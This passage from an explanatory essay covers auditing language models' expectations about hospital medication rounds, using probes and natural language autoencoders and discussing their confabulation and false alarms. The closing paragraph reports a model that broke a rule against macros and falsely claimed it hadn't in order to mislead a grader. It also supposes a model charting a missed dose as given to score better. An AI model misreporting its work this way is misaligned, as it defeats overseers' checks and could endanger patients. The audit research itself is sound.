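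This is awkward for an audit of scripts. The story is obviously about a nurse giving out tablets, but the auditor needs to know whether the model represents the detail that the patient swallowed them.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains why training doesn't remove such errors. The reconstructor only needs enough information to rebuild the hidden state, so training doesn't penalize a false addition if the rebuilt state comes out the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the consequences using 40 conversations. When a monitor had to choose between the true account of a hidden state and accounts of other states, it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent accounts with one, two or four claims changed, it chose correctly only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reporting that "the patient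 left the tablets" instead of "the patient took the tablets" would be a one-claim error.

Longer training may make this worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that autoencoders for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models produced more unsupported details as training continued, even as their descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate in Claude models, but the two studies used different models and measures, so both findings could be right. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer to describe the whole range of hidden states that would fit its description. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in false details.

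#### Tests on auditing tasks

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions help with the kind of question an auditor would ask. They asked Qwen3-8B about properties of a text that it could probably detect but had little practice in reporting, such as the writer's age group or native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that a model doesn't report.

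Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than either when it read only the text, so it is the better tool for identifying the writer's native language. It can't replace them in an audit of Qwen, because its answers show what can be inferred from the text, not what Qwen represented internally.

The results for predicting behaviour were less encouraging. In one test, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. A judge then read a description of Qwen's hidden state and decided whether the square had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor any of the researchers' improvements raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work in which several methods based on hidden states, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting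 whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An audit would have to make similar predictions to reveal a mistake before it happens.

Rewarding accurate claims in a short final stage of training made the descriptions more truthful. But using the reward throughout a long training run made the descriptions vague and hedged, which an auditor could easily mistake for caution.

### How many alarms would be right

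Even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms when mistakes are rare. Suppose that a hospital runs a model on 10,000 event descriptions and that the model misrepresents 1% of them. A probe catches 97% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. These rates are invented, and they are generous to the probe:

| | Misrepresented | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 97 | 297 | 394 |
| No alarm | 3 | 9,603 | 9,606 |
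| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{misrepresented} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{97}{97 + 297} \approx 0.25$$

so staff would check about four descriptions for every real error. A second check with the same rates would raise this to about 91%, leaving 94 true alarms and 9 false ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first. Two probes on the same hidden states would probably share many of their errors, so asking the model a question, or having a person read the note, would make a better second check.

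Checking a text at many points makes a false alarm more likely. If a probe has a 3% false-alarm rate at each of 50 tokens and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag $1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$ of correct texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript when they looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, and flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing tests, which seems to be why they were flagged.

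An audit can detect a class of mistakes more easily than single ones. If all 100 misrepresented descriptions involve tablets left at the bedside, 97% of that class will raise an alarm, compared with 3% of all other descriptions. The pattern would be obvious once the descriptions were grouped correctly. The auditor still has to think of the grouping and rule out the possibility that the probe fails on the unusual wording of bedside stories.

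### Whose script is the reference

An auditor can't judge a model's expectation wrong without a standard, and people's scripts differ. In a 1979 experiment, Margaret Steffensen, Chitra Joag-Dev and Richard Anderson gave people from India and the United States two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. Each group read the letter about its own culture faster, remembered more of it, and distorted the other letter to fit its own customs. For example, the American bride followed a family tradition by wearing her grandmother's wedding dress, but one Indian reader remembered the dress as old and out of fashion.

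Much of the research on scripts also rests on narrow samples. The restaurant norms of Bower and colleagues came from students at one American university. A model that expected people to pay before eating would look wrong by those norms, though it might have correctly learned how people buy lunch elsewhere.

Hospital procedures are better documented, but they also vary. Hospitals may differ on which drugs a second nurse must check, or on when patients may keep and take their own tablets. A model that treats a tablet left at the bedside as normal could be wrong on one ward and right on another. The auditor should therefore state the hospital's procedure in the test stories and check whether the model's expectations change when the procedure does. A model with only one script would fail this test, even if that script matched the auditor's.

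Some questions have no single answer, so the reference should be a range of answers. An auditor could survey nurses from several countries, much as Lepori and colleagues used people's judgements of disputed events, and count the model as wrong only where most of the nurses agree.

### What inspection can and can't add

The best argument for inspection is that knowing a model's mechanism can help people predict failures nobody has tested for. Tang and colleagues used the removal tag to predict which new box problems their models would get wrong. Behavioural tests can cover only the cases someone has thought of, and there are too many combinations of patients, drugs and interruptions to try them all.

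However, a probe can decode information that the model never uses, and a model's answer can differ from its internal signal. If a model gathers facts only when a question comes, as Tang and colleagues' models did, a probe at "The ward was quiet" might also find no record of the dose, even though the model would answer correctly when asked. The auditor would then wrongly report that the model lacks the expectation. Repeating the probe just after a question about the dose would help, but it would no longer give much warning before the answer.

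Access to a model limits which of these checks can be run. The coherence tests need only the model's outputs, though they work best with its probabilities, which companies don't always provide. The test of how a model learns new tasks requires training it further. Probes, interventions and autoencoders need the hidden states, which in practice means the weights or the developer's cooperation. Outsiders can inspect open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for several of them. A hospital that uses a closed model must rely on the developer to inspect it, and can't assume that findings from an open model apply to it.

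With full access, an audit could support some claims about the medication script today and not others:

| Claim | Could an audit support it? |
|---|---|
| The model's answers distinguish doses that patients took from doses they didn't, in the kinds of story tested | Yes, from outputs alone |
| Its hidden states carry this distinction better than a strong text-only baseline | Yes, if the probe works on new wordings |
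| It uses this information when it writes about the next dose | Yes, if a selective intervention has the predicted effects |
| It has no wrong expectations about giving medication | No, because the tests cover only the expectations someone thought to check |
| It has a coherent world model of the ward | No, because good probes can coexist with incoherent behaviour |
| It will record doses correctly when it works on its own | No, because that also depends on what it is trying to achieve |

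The last claim fails even if the model's event knowledge is perfect. In one training task that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its hidden states presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. If those descriptions were right, the model accurately represented what it had done but gave a false report because that seemed likely to score better. A model with a flawless medication script could record a missed dose as given for the same reason. To find out whether it would, researchers have to test it in situations where a false report could improve its score, for example by penalizing incomplete charts.
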